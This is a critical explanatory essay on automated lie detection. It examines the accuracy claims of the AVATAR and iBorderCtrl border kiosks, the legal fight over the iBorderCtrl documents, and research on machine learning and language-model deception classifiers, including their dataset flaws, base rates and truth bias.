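AVATAR's patent application, *Embedded Conversational Agent-Based Kiosk for Automated Interviewing* (2013), describes the mock-bomb test. Some volunteers spent five to seven minutes assembling a fake bomb from a pipe, a timer, a battery and a switch, and packed it in a bag with clothes. Others packed only clothes. The kiosk then asked everyone a few ordinary border questions and showed them a picture of the same bomb with the switch, battery and leads missing. Volunteers who had built the bomb spent 29 percent of the time looking at the area where the switch had been, compared with 13 percent for the others.

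The inventors turned this difference into a rule. A volunteer counted as innocent if they looked at that area less than 23 percent of the time and their pupils widened by less than 0.28 millimetres. The rule classified 36 of 41 people (88 percent) correctly. But the inventors seem to have chosen the cut-offs using the same 41 people, so the figure is probably too high.

The eye-tracking part of the test works as a concealed information test, so it needs a detail that only the guilty know. The kiosk showed volunteers the bomb they had just built, but border officers don't know what a real attacker's bomb looks like.

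In autumn 2010 the team took the kiosk to a workshop in Warsaw for European border guards. The patent application gives voice results for 29 guards, 16 of whom had built a fake bomb. The most important question was whether anyone had given them a prohibited item to carry, because only the bomb makers had to lie about it. The bomb makers' voices were no higher than those of the other guards, but their pitch varied 25 percent more. All the guards spoke in a high, tense voice and said the interview made them nervous.

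Doug Derrick, the lead developer, said that in Warsaw the kiosk had detected every bomb maker but had also produced some false positives, according to Security Today's *Facial Lie Detection Tech Being Developed for Airports, Border Crossings* (2011). This result means little without the number of false positives, because a machine that flagged every guard would also have detected every bomb maker.

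The team returned to Warsaw in 2011 and gave 37 border guards a visa to use at a pretend checkpoint (Elkins, Derrick and Gariup, 2012, *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*). The four guards who were most confident that they could lie were chosen to play imposters. The day before, the researchers told these four that the visa gave the wrong date and place of birth, and asked them to tell the kiosk that the details were correct. The kiosk's software identified all four imposters and wrongly flagged two other people.

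The researchers reported an accuracy of about 94 percent, but a machine that passed everyone would have been right about 89 percent of the time. They did not report testing their rule on new people. On average, the four imposters looked at the date of birth about twice as long as the others, but they varied so much that one or two of them could account for the difference. The imposters also knew where the mistake was, while the other guards had no mistake to notice. An honest traveller who noticed a misprint might also look at it for longer.

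The signs of guilt changed from one experiment to the next. Variation in pitch distinguished the bomb makers in 2010, but neither it nor pupil size distinguished the imposters in 2011. Both bomb makers and imposters looked longer at the telling detail. In a later Canadian test, pretend smugglers revealed themselves by avoiding looking at a picture of drugs, according to San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018).

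Aaron Elkins, one of AVATAR's main developers, accepts that no single sign works everywhere and argues that each situation needs its own combination of measures. This has some basis in theory. *Autonomous Scientifically Controlled Screening Systems for Detecting Information Purposely Concealed by Individuals* (Twyman, Lowry and colleagues, 2014) describes a kiosk designed using both orienting theory, in which people turn towards something significant, and defensive response theory, in which they avoid a threat. But if looking longer and looking away can both indicate guilt, researchers need to predict which they will see and then test the prediction on new people. Otherwise they can find a sign of guilt in almost any set of recordings.

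### Real travellers at Nogales and Bucharest

The first trials with real travellers took place at Nogales, Arizona, in the winter of 2011–12 and in August 2012. People who often cross the Mexican border can apply to a US trusted-traveller programme that lets them use a faster lane. If they pass a background check, an officer interviews them, asking roughly 20 standard questions. Applications were growing faster than the number of officers, so US Customs and Border Protection let the researchers test a machine that asked the questions.

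In *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues reported 258 interviews, 134 in the first round and 124 in the second. They had only six weeks to prepare for the first round, so they used the voice sensor alone. The software was supposed to flag an answer only if the applicant's voice differed greatly from their normal voice. It flagged 34 percent of answers in the first round and 39 percent in the second, or about five per interview. One applicant had 16 of 21 answers flagged.

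Most of these flags were probably false alarms, because the applicants had already passed a background check and officers rejected few people at the interview stage. Nunamaker and colleagues did not check whether the flagged answers were lies, so nobody knows how many flags were false. They left testing the system's accuracy to future trials.

They did compare the flags given to American and Mexican citizens, found no significant difference and concluded that the software was not biased by citizenship. This is only partly reassuring, because software can flag two groups equally often and still be wrong more often about one of them. Detecting that would require knowing who had lied.

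The trial mainly tested whether the kiosk was practical, and the observers recorded several problems. The software sometimes registered "yes" as "no" or background noise as an answer. One woman had to repeat her answers nearly a dozen times, and her interview ended early. In the first round the kiosk spoke only English, which excluded many applicants. When the researchers added Spanish, 47 percent chose it. A question about using other names confused people who had changed their surname when they married. One applicant called the system "cool" and another "creepy".

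The researchers did not measure whether the kiosk saved time. Some officers interviewed applicants themselves and then sent them to the kiosk, which duplicated the work. Others didn't know the results were available on a tablet. One thought "voice quality", which the software used as a sign of stress, meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer. Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station* described the animated figure as the border agency's newest officer, but the observers thought some officers saw it more as an academic experiment.

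Frontex, the EU's border agency, sponsored the next trial, at Bucharest's main airport from 9 to 13 December 2013. This was AVATAR's first field test at a working European border, according to *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (University of Arizona, 2013). Arriving passengers could volunteer to scan their passports and answer the kiosk's questions in English or Romanian. Border guards then received a summary of each volunteer's answers and behaviour.

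The published results from Bucharest describe passengers' opinions of the kiosk. *Automated Credibility Assessment for Border Security*, a set of slides by Elkins, reports that 90 percent liked it, 96 percent found it easy to use and 75 percent would use it again. The passengers were volunteers, so they were probably more favourable than the average passenger. Elkins gave no accuracy figure. To calculate one, someone would have had to investigate the passengers afterwards, including those the kiosk had passed.

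Two later tests again used pretend travellers. In June 2015, 210 people packed bags and went through a mock checkpoint with several kiosks at a TSA test centre. In Ottawa, 82 volunteers answered 17 questions in a mock customs interview, and half of them carried a package of pretend drugs. San Diego State University said the Ottawa test took place at an airport. But the Canada Border Services Agency said it had tested the machine only in a laboratory setting and that the experiment had significant limitations, according to Airport Benchmarking's *AI lie detector developed for airport security*.

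### How the accuracy claims changed

AVATAR's developers claimed the highest accuracy early on. Derrick told The Daily Wildcat, the University of Arizona's student newspaper, that the sensor system was right 84 percent of the time, and 93 percent when combined with voice analysis. In 2011 he told Security Today that accuracy in laboratory studies was about 89 percent. Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use* gives the claimed success rate after the Canadian test as 60 to 75 percent.

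The claimed accuracy did not fall steadily, though. Airport Benchmarking reported that after the Canadian test, Discern, a company promoting the kiosk, claimed 80 to 85 percent accuracy. These figures can't show whether AVATAR got better or worse, because the developers changed the sensors, the task and the participants between experiments.

The lower range is more believable because, in the early experiments with published details, the researchers seem to have developed their rules and measured their accuracy on the same small groups. In the bell-curve model, 60 to 75 percent correct at a balanced threshold corresponds to an accuracy index (A) of 0.64 to 0.83, which is below the median for laboratory polygraph tests. None of the AVATAR figures appears to come from real travellers whose answers had been independently checked.

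The developers usually compared their results with the 54 percent that people achieve when they judge lies unaided. This is a low bar, because border officers can also check documents and databases and search bags. Professional interviewers also did better than 54 percent in an experiment that AVATAR's inventors described in their patent application. Some volunteers stole a ring from an office, and the interviewers then judged whether each person was guilty. They judged 71 percent of the 66 people correctly.

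A laser that measured each person's heartbeat from the neck was right 56 to 68 percent of the time, depending on which questions the inventors used. They also tried combining the laser's results with the interviewers' judgements in various ways. The best combination, which they chose after seeing how all of them performed, was right 79 percent of the time. It flagged 90 percent of the thieves, but also 31 percent of the innocent people.

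### iBorderCtrl's virtual policeman

The European Union's iBorderCtrl project started in 2016 with 4.5 million euros of EU research money and 13 partners. It aimed to speed up checks on non-EU citizens crossing the EU's land borders, and it ran pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece.

Before their journey, travellers logged on to a website, uploaded a picture of their passport and answered questions from an animated policeman while a webcam recorded their face. They received a code to show at the border, where a guard scanned it and saw a score out of 100. Other parts of the system checked documents, compared faces and searched for hidden people.

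The lie detector came from an earlier system called Silent Talker, which researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University had patented and were selling through a company. The researchers agreed with psychologists that no single sign, such as looking away, reveals a lie. They used a neural network, which is software that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. They hoped it would find combinations of small movements that nobody had thought to look for. They called these movements micro-gestures, such as an eye going from fully open to half open.

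O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how the software turns a face into a score. It first finds the face and eyes in each video frame and records their state, for example whether the left eye is closed. It then summarises each second of video as 38 numbers. The network gives each of these one-second windows a score between −1 for truthful and +1 for deceptive. The score for a whole answer, *D*, is the average over its *n* windows:

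*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) ÷ *n*

The software classifies an answer as truthful if *D* is −0.05 or lower and as deceptive if *D* is 0.05 or higher. It does not classify answers with scores in between.

To train the network, O'Shea and colleagues recorded 32 volunteers. The 15 in the truthful group packed a suitcase with clothes and toiletries and answered 13 questions about themselves and the suitcase. The 17 in the deceptive group received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative. A team member also put a pretend forbidden item in their suitcase, such as soap powder for drugs or a test tube for an infectious disease. The animated policeman was not ready, so the volunteers saw a still picture of him while a researcher controlled the questions.

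### Why 75 percent says little about real travellers

The developers tested the network in two ways and got very different results. First, they divided the one-second windows at random into 70 percent for training, 20 percent for adjustments and 10 percent for the final test. The best network classified about 97 percent of the test windows correctly. But the training and test data included windows from the same volunteers. Each volunteer was in either the truthful or the deceptive group for the whole interview, so the network could get the right answer by recognising the person.

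The windows were also very similar to one another. There were 86,586 of them from 448 videos, or about 193 per video. Without overlap, 193 one-second windows would last more than three minutes, far longer than it takes to give a first name, so the windows must have overlapped heavily. A window in the test data could therefore be almost identical to one in the training data.

In the second, fairer test, the developers trained the network on 30 volunteers and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times. Accuracy averaged 76 percent for truthful people and 74 percent for liars, hence the figure of about 75 percent.

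Accuracy varied widely from person to person, from 38 to 100 percent for truthful volunteers and from 10 to 100 percent for liars. With only nine results in each group, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the average is 57 to 94 percent for truthful people and 47 to 100 percent for liars, so the result for liars is compatible with guessing.

Javier Sánchez-Monedero and Lina Dencik argued in *The politics of deceptive borders* that the network had probably learned quirks of these few volunteers. The thousands of windows came from only 30 people, so they were not independent examples, and 30 people are very few for a model with 38 inputs.

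They also noted that one of the inputs was the person's gender. Seven of the 10 women were in the deceptive group, compared with 10 of the 22 men. Classifying every woman as a liar and every man as truthful would have been correct for 19 of the 32 volunteers, or 59 percent. Nobody has shown that the network learned this rule, but the gender imbalance between the groups could have led it to.

Even a perfect result would not have shown that the network detected lies. The deceptive volunteers also had to remember a false identity and had just seen someone plant a forbidden item in their luggage. The network might have responded to the effort of remembering or the strangeness of the situation. A real smuggler usually travels under their own name and can answer most of a border guard's questions truthfully. An honest traveller may be exhausted or afraid of being turned back.

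O'Shea and colleagues described their study as initial work. They said they had too little training data, the groups were unbalanced by gender and ethnicity, and they had not yet tuned the network. They expected more volunteers to improve its accuracy. That may be right, but more volunteers acting out the same scenes would not show whether the software works on real travellers.

### One honest traveller

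A reporter tried iBorderCtrl before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. According to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*, she answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software classified four of her answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman said the result meant she should have further checks, but nobody carried them out. She learned the details only after formally requesting her personal data.

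One traveller's result can't establish an error rate, but hers is close to what the developers' own figures predict. In their fairer test, about 24 percent of the verdicts on truthful people were wrong. If that rate applies to each answer separately, an honest person who answers 16 questions should expect about four false alarms. If the errors are also independent, the chance of getting no false alarms is about 1 in 90.

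### From 32 volunteers to a border queue

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also asked what would happen if the software were as accurate at the border as in the developers' fairer test. It would catch 73.66 percent of liars and flag 24.45 percent of honest travellers. If 5 percent of travellers lied, only 13.7 percent of those flagged would be liars.

The table applies the same error rates to 100,000 travellers. The last column is the false positive index.

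| Share of travellers who lie | Liars caught | Liars missed | Honest travellers flagged | Honest travellers flagged per liar caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3,683 | 1,317 | 23,228 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 737 | 263 | 24,206 | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74 | 26 | 24,426 | 332 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 3 | 24,448 | 3,319 |

About one traveller in four would have to be lying for the software's flags to be right as often as wrong. Nobody knows the true share of liars, and it depends on what counts as a lie. Small lies about shopping may be common, but lies by people planning an attack are extremely rare, so the software would look more useful for catching minor lies than for catching attackers.

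In every row, guards would have to deal with roughly 25,000 flagged travellers out of 100,000. If each one took an extra five minutes, that would add more than 2,000 hours of work to a system meant to make border checks faster. Guards could save that time by ignoring the flags, but then the interview would have no purpose.

These figures are probably optimistic, because they hold only if the software works as well on real travellers as it did on the volunteers and nobody learns how to fool it.

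The border pilots could have replaced these assumptions with evidence but did not. The European Commissioner for Home Affairs later admitted that the project had not evaluated what share of people the software classified as possible liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. The Commissioner was answering parliamentary questions from Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of the European Parliament.

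### The fight over the documents

In March 2019 Breyer also sued for the release of documents on whether iBorderCtrl was ethical and legal. The Commission had said that independent experts had reviewed the project and confirmed its scientific assumptions, but it refused to publish their assessment. Italian researchers had used freedom of information laws to obtain hundreds of pages about the project, many completely blacked out.

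The EU's research agency argued that releasing the documents would harm the companies and universities involved. Its lawyer told the court that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary" at this stage, because nobody was yet deciding whether to use the technology. The agency also said that a project could receive EU money even if its methods were not scientifically recognised. These details come from Patrick Breyer's web page *iBorderCtrl*, which gives his side of the case.

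The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that heard the case, ruled partly in Breyer's favour in December 2021. It said the public could see the parts of the documents that discussed the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. But it allowed the agency to withhold information about iBorderCtrl's own technology to protect commercial interests. The agency then released many documents, with large parts blacked out.

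Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest outweighed the companies' interests and that people should be able to examine such research before it is finished. The Court of Justice denied him full access in September 2023. According to Breyer, however, the ruling means that the EU can treat only the "tools and technologies" that a research project developed as trade secrets.

The parts that stayed secret include those most useful for judging the system: how the project assessed false positives and false negatives, how it dealt with the risk of stigmatising groups, and what it concluded about the legality of its technology. The main public evidence of accuracy is therefore still the study of 32 volunteers, by a team that included people with a commercial interest in the lie detector.

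### The developers' defence

The developers of both systems said they were doing research and that a human officer would make the decisions. Derrick said the kiosk was there to support officers and would not make the final decision. This was largely true of the trials. At Nogales, taking part was voluntary, and AVATAR did not decide whether anyone's application succeeded. The iBorderCtrl test was also voluntary, and the Hungarian policeman let the reporter through without further checks.

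But having an officer make the final decision does not make an inaccurate score useful. The officer needs to know how often the score is wrong, and neither project could provide that error rate. Some officers at Nogales avoided the problem by not looking at the results, which protected applicants from false alarms but meant the system did not help officers find liars.

iBorderCtrl's website went further and said that because the test was voluntary, problems such as discrimination "therefore cannot occur". This doesn't follow. Travellers can agree to a test that is less accurate for people like them, especially if nobody has measured the difference. Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EU's data protection watchdog, told The Intercept he was concerned that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin.

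The Commission said that the iBorderCtrl research project included no plans to pilot or deploy a working system. But Breyer reported that the partners had ambitions beyond research, citing hidden passages in the project's communications plan that campaigners had recovered by technical means. According to these passages, the partners recognised that using the lie detector at borders would require a new law, and they planned to promote such reforms among members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities.

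### What followed

AVATAR's developers kept looking for customers. Elkins listed a planned $4.8 million project at the Woodlands checkpoint between Singapore and Malaysia, which 180,000 people crossed each day. He also listed a pilot for American Airlines passengers at London's Heathrow airport. In April 2018 he said the system was "fully ready for implementation", but San Diego State University reported that nobody was yet using it officially. Canada's border agency had no plans to go beyond its experiment. In the title of its summary, Privacy International gave speed as the obstacle in the United States, although saving officers' time had been one of the main reasons for building the kiosk.

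iBorderCtrl's pilots were due to end in August 2019. The European Parliament later expressed concern about the project, and the EU has since passed a law on artificial intelligence that covers lie detectors at borders. But the EU also paid for a follow-up project called TRESSPASS, which again tested technology to "assess the sincerity of the traveller and his statements".

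## Do machine learning and language models detect lies more accurately?

iBorderCtrl's network learned from only 32 volunteers. Other researchers have trained thousands of lie-detecting programs, some on many thousands of examples, and a large share of these analyse people's words instead of their faces. In tests where half of the statements are lies, programs that analyse words are right about 74 percent of the time on average. The median laboratory polygraph test would be right about 78 percent of the time at a balanced threshold.

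### How a program learns to classify statements

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method in four steps. Researchers collect true and false statements and label each one. They turn each statement into numbers, for example by counting how often the speaker mentions a time or place. A program called a *classifier* then looks for differences between the numbers for true and false statements. Finally, the researchers test the classifier, ideally on statements left out of the previous step.

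One of the simplest classifiers multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, *z*. It then converts the score into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose that *z* = 1 − 0.3 × details + 0.2 × negations, where both are counted per 100 words and the weights are invented. A traveller whose account has five details and two negations gets a *z* of −0.1, which gives a 48 percent probability of lying. Another traveller, with two details and three negations, gets a *z* of 1 and a probability of 73 percent. With the threshold at 50 percent, the program flags only the second traveller.

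Training finds the weights that best fit the labels, so the classifier will use anything that separates the two groups of statements, whether or not it relates to lying.

Newer programs replace the counts with *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Researchers can also *fine-tune* a language model by training it further on labelled statements. The easiest method is to *prompt* a large language model such as GPT-4o by asking it whether a statement is a lie.

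### What 25 years of research found

Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers, and could combine results from 3,653 classifiers tested on 97 datasets. The average accuracy was 74.4 percent (95 percent interval 71.2 to 77.4), after adjusting for datasets with unequal numbers of lies and truths. If a classifier with this accuracy makes both kinds of error equally often, its accuracy index (A) is about 0.82.

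The narrow interval applies to the average and is a poor guide to how any one program performs. Real differences between reports and datasets, rather than chance, accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in the results. The average may also be too high, because researchers tend to publish their successes. Loconte and colleagues had no way to test for this.

The classifiers did especially badly when one kind of statement was much more common than the other. When 90 percent of the statements were of one kind, their expected accuracy was 83.6 percent, lower than the 90 percent a program would get by always choosing the common kind. Agencies that screen people nearly always face such an imbalance.

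Much of the research also doesn't resemble police work. Of the 289 reports, 120 were about fake reviews and 82 percent used only English. Most studied complete fabrications, although real liars often add a false detail to a mostly true story. Predicted accuracy was 62 percent for offline experiments, which include face-to-face interviews, and 80.5 percent for online ones. The offline figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 45 to 76 percent. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies did better because they had more statements to train on.

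More advanced methods helped little. Classifiers that used embeddings were only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than those that used features such as parts of speech or the share of words that express emotion, and 1.6 points less accurate than those that used counts of words and phrases. Language models that researchers usually fine-tune, such as BERT, were 3.5 points more accurate than older statistical classifiers. Large language models were 1.2 points less accurate than the older classifiers, but this result comes from only 12 reports, and most of the researchers prompted the models without training them to detect lies.

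Only 24 percent of the classifiers had been tested on a separate dataset. Their accuracy in those tests was, on average, 4.7 points lower than in tests within a single dataset. The drop can be much larger. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which a classifier trained on false opinions did no better than guessing on false statements about people's plans.

### How bad labels change the score

A classifier's score is only as reliable as the labels used to test it. Researchers could check every statement in only 12.46 percent of the reports, for example because they had watched the same video as the volunteer who described it. In 38 percent, they told volunteers to lie or tell the truth and assumed they did. In 26 percent, they inferred who had lied from evidence such as a court's decision or other people's impressions.

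The table shows the accuracy that Loconte and colleagues' statistical model predicts for each kind of label.

| How researchers decided which statements were lies | Predicted accuracy | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Checked each statement | 82.2% | 76.3 to 86.7% |
| Told people to lie or tell the truth | 87.9% | 83.5 to 90.9% |
| Inferred it from plausible evidence, such as court decisions | 77.0% | 69.8 to 82.8% |
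| Inferred it from unreliable evidence, such as people's impressions | 12.8% | 9.0 to 18.3% |

Three of these figures are higher than the overall average of 74.4 percent because they reflect the mix of lies and truths in the datasets, many of which were lopsided, rather than equal numbers of each. The rows can be compared with one another, but 50 percent is not the right benchmark for guessing.

Random mistakes in the labels make a classifier look worse than it is. If it is right with probability *a*, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy will be:

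*a* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e*

A classifier that is right 80 percent of the time will therefore score only 74 percent if one label in ten is wrong.

The 12.8 percent in the last row is best ignored, though. Random mistakes in the labels can't explain a figure that low, because a classifier would match about half the labels even if they were all assigned by coin toss. If a program really were wrong 87 percent of the time, its users could detect lies accurately by reversing every verdict. Loconte and colleagues warn that nearly all the unreliable labels came from online sources, so their model could not separate the effect of the labels from other features of those datasets.

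A classifier can also look better at detecting lies than it is if the true and false statements differ in some way unrelated to lying. A quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from the travel website TripAdvisor, but researchers paid people through another website to write the fake ones. A classifier can do well on these reviews by learning how the two groups of writers differ. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model that classified 92 percent of such reviews correctly, but this is weak evidence that the model can detect lies.

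Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove such clues by giving honest and deceptive writers the same task, which was to write a persuasive argument for a given statement. They also asked the writers whether they believed the statement, and counted a text as deceptive if its writer did not, even if the statement was true. For example, someone who thought that the sun went round the Earth would be deceptive if they argued that the Earth went round the sun.

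The classifiers did little better than guessing on these texts, and sometimes worse. On an older collection of opinions, programs trained for the task had scored between 0.7 and 0.8, where guessing gives about 0.5. None of the linguistic features that Velutharambath and colleagues measured was significantly related to deception in the new texts. Some features were related to deception in the older collections, but not consistently. For example, language that scored as more "authentic" was associated with honesty in statements of opinion but with lying in personal stories.

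This is good evidence that many classifiers had learned the quirks of a dataset. It is weaker evidence about police interviews because someone inventing an alibi, unlike someone arguing for something they don't believe, has to make up events and may get details wrong or contradict themselves.

Velutharambath and colleagues also describe research that raises concerns about using these tools on travellers or asylum seekers. People speaking a second language tend to give simpler and less detailed accounts even when truthful, and classifiers often associate such accounts with lying. Culture also affects the language liars use. Those from individualistic cultures say "I" less often than truthful people do, while those from collectivist cultures say it more often.

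### Training on courtroom videos

*Can lies be faked?* (2022) describes a collection of courtroom clips as the only public video dataset for lie detection in which the speakers had a lot to lose. The collection has become the standard dataset for this kind of research.

The collection has 121 clips of 56 defendants and witnesses, averaging 28 seconds each, according to Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*. The clips are labeled by the outcome of the case, generally as deceptive after a guilty verdict and truthful after an acquittal or exoneration. This gives 61 clips labeled deceptive and 60 labeled truthful.

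A verdict is a poor label for whether a defendant lied in a given half-minute of speech. A guilty defendant may say many true things in court, and a jury may acquit a liar for lack of evidence. Jurors also watch how people behave when they testify. If they disbelieve defendants who seem nervous, a classifier trained on their verdicts may learn to predict whom jurors distrust rather than who is lying.

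The clips also contain clues unrelated to lying. Some come from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, so the truthful clips may differ from the others in setting or mood. *Can lies be faked?* cites research showing that the dataset has a gender bias that a classifier can exploit. There are about two clips per speaker, so a program may recognise someone from its training data unless researchers put all of each person's clips in either the training set or the test set. Some of the cases are famous, such as Jodi Arias's trial, and a large language model's training data may include reports of the verdict.

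According to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023), the team that created the dataset reported 60 to 75 percent accuracy, compared with 62 percent for human observers. Miah and colleagues later compared several programs on the courtroom clips and on a laboratory dataset in which 80 people each recorded two true and two false descriptions of someone they knew. The first four rows of the table are for the same type of neural network.

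| Program and material | Courtroom clips | Laboratory clips |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, transcript only | 64% | 64% |
| Neural network, sound only | 61% | 60% |
| Neural network, images only | 82% | 54% |
| Neural network, all three | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, transcript and some labelled examples | 80% | 56% |

Adding sound and images to the transcript raised the network's accuracy by 19 points on the courtroom clips but lowered it by about 4 points on the laboratory clips. Miah and colleagues suggest that people in court showed signs of lying because they had not rehearsed, while the laboratory volunteers could hide such signs.

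A less flattering explanation is that the network had learned to recognise the speakers, or whether they were men or women, rather than signs of lying. That could help a great deal with the courtroom clips, but not in the laboratory, where each volunteer told as many lies as truths. If this explanation is right, accuracy from images alone should fall to about 50 percent in the laboratory, and it fell to 54 percent. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct, but it gives an agency little reason to expect that adding cameras will help.

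Language models that can process video did badly without further training. With both images and transcripts, Qwen2-VL was right about 64 percent of the time on the courtroom clips and 53 percent on the laboratory clips. These models usually process only a few frames per second and can miss brief movements. Another model described a woman as making "minimal hand gestures" in a clip where people had noted complex hand movements.

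### Contests with unfamiliar recordings

Two recent contests tested whether detectors work on recordings unlike those they were trained on. In the first, described in *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025), teams trained their programs on the courtroom clips and two laboratory datasets. The best of the 21 teams scored 62.4 percent.

Zhu and colleagues organised the second contest in 2026 and added clips from a television game to the training data. The best of the 18 teams reached 71.4 percent accuracy, but the next two reached only 57.6 and 57.2 percent. The runner-up also had an extremely low F1 score, which reflects both missed lies and false alarms. Its two scores imply that its program gave nearly every clip the same verdict. A program that always gave that verdict would have been right at least 56 percent of the time.

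The winning team used software to measure facial movements and emotions and turned the measurements into sentences, which might describe a movement as "clearly active". A large language model interpreted these sentences, and the program combined the model's analysis with other information. The team's lead looks too large to be luck alone. If other teams can repeat the result on new recordings, it will be the best evidence so far that language models can help detect lies from video.

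Press coverage has been more enthusiastic. *Detecting Deception*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, claimed in its subtitle that machine learning could spot lies better than a polygraph. In its main example, Wasiq Khan's team at Liverpool John Moores University filmed 100 volunteers in a mock border interview and analysed their faces with Silent Talker, the system behind iBorderCtrl's lie detector. Accuracy was between 72 and 78 percent, so even the best result only matched a typical laboratory polygraph test. The team kept back 20 interviews for testing, which is too few for a precise figure. Khan acknowledged that volunteers who face no consequences may not behave like real liars.

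The magazine's other example, a program by Julia Hirschberg's team at Columbia University, reached 73 percent accuracy by combining speech and facial expressions from a game in which celebrities describe a hidden object. Whether this is good depends on how many of the test clips were lies. According to Zhu and colleagues, 862 of the 1,049 statements in the full collection were lies, so a program that labeled every statement a lie would be right 82 percent of the time.

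Some newer systems also explain their verdicts. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write a short report that lists what it found in the video and sound, gives its reasoning and then states a verdict. Commercial language models drafted the training reports, and people corrected them. Huang and colleagues want investigators to check the reasoning, but a convincing report can still be wrong. Even if two people agree that a speaker hesitated, their agreement doesn't show that hesitation is a sign of lying.

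The same project produced a more useful test. Huang and colleagues collected 1,695 clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of a show in which three contestants claim the same identity and two are impostors. The game is the same in all four countries, so researchers can test whether a detector trained in one country works in another. They will have to compare its accuracy with the two-thirds they would get by calling every contestant an impostor.

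### Truth bias in language models

Large language models often label most statements as true, whoever made them. Researchers call this *truth bias*, and people have it too. It is sensible in ordinary life, because most of what people say is true, but in a test where half of the statements are lies, it makes a model miss many of them.

Velutharambath and colleagues found a strong truth bias in language models given simple instructions, including larger models. The bias may have arisen because the models, in their explanations, treated correct facts and personal opinions as signs of honesty, although a liar can use both. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step before answering, the models instead labelled too many statements as deceptive.

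In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether better instructions would help language models detect lies. They took 700 statements from five datasets, including hotel reviews, trial transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating in a quiz. Four language models judged every statement using instructions based on each of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, the models also received relevant passages from books and papers about the theory. This produced 39,200 judgements.

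The models were right 54.6 percent of the time, about as often as people are. They labelled 58.3 percent of the statements as true. If exactly half the statements were lies, the models caught about 46 percent of the lies and mistook about 37 percent of the true statements for lies. The extra passages made no difference to accuracy.

The choice of theory changed how often the models labelled statements as true much more than it changed their accuracy. The models labelled only 32 percent of the statements as true when they followed the theory that liars avoid details others could check, and 88 percent when they followed Levine's theory that people are honest by default. Accuracy stayed between 51 and 59 percent across all seven theories, so in polygraph terms the instructions moved the threshold but hardly changed the accuracy index.

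An agency could therefore make a language model call more or fewer statements lies by rewriting a few sentences of its instructions, without making it any better at telling lies from truth. Whoever writes the instructions would be deciding, perhaps without realising it, whether it is worse to disbelieve a truthful person or to believe a liar.

The bias also depends on the situation. Markowitz and Levine report that in their earlier study, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to judge people truthful when they described their friends, but to judge them to be lying when they were questioned about cheating. Police therefore can't assume that a model with a truth bias in ordinary tests will also tend to judge suspects truthful.

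### Is there a ceiling at 70 to 75 percent?

Loconte and colleagues argue that the accuracy of lie detection from words has reached a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent. Their main reason is that different methods give similar results. Trained people who score a statement for features such as sensory detail are right about 70 percent of the time. Interviewers who make lying mentally harder to expose liars reach 71 percent. Classifiers average 74 percent, and 25 years of progress in computing have not raised that average by much.

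The agreement between these figures is less impressive than it looks because, as Loconte and colleagues point out, researchers have often tested the manual methods on the same small samples they used to develop them, which inflates the results. Accuracy also varies around the average. Many classifiers scored well above 75 percent, though the best-known examples come from the hotel reviews and the courtroom clips, where a program can succeed without detecting lies.

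The more serious objection is that most of the classifiers are old. The review covers reports published up to the end of 2025, and nearly half the classifiers it found used traditional statistical methods. The strongest language models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of those classifiers. Markowitz and Levine used four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the Claude model was the most accurate. But they did not fine-tune the models, and researchers do not yet seem to have published a comparable test of the strongest models.

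A more capable model can only use information that is there, however. Suppose that half of all lies look exactly like true statements, and half of all true statements look exactly like lies. Any detector, however advanced, has to guess in those cases. More generally, if a share *o* of each group is indistinguishable from the other, and half of the statements are lies, then:

best possible accuracy = 1 − *o* ÷ 2

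A ceiling of 75 percent would mean that *o* is one half, but nobody has measured *o*. A program that exceeded 75 percent would show that *o* is below one half, whereas the failure of weaker programs to do so can't show that *o* is that high. The value must also vary with the kind of lie, since a long account of a journey gives a liar more chances to make a mistake than a one-word denial does.

Accuracy also depends on what information the detector has. Markowitz and Levine note that the two best ways to catch a lie are evidence and confessions, and that their test allowed neither. A model that could compare a suspect's story with phone records and train timetables might do much better than 75 percent, but it would be checking facts rather than judging honesty from the way someone speaks.

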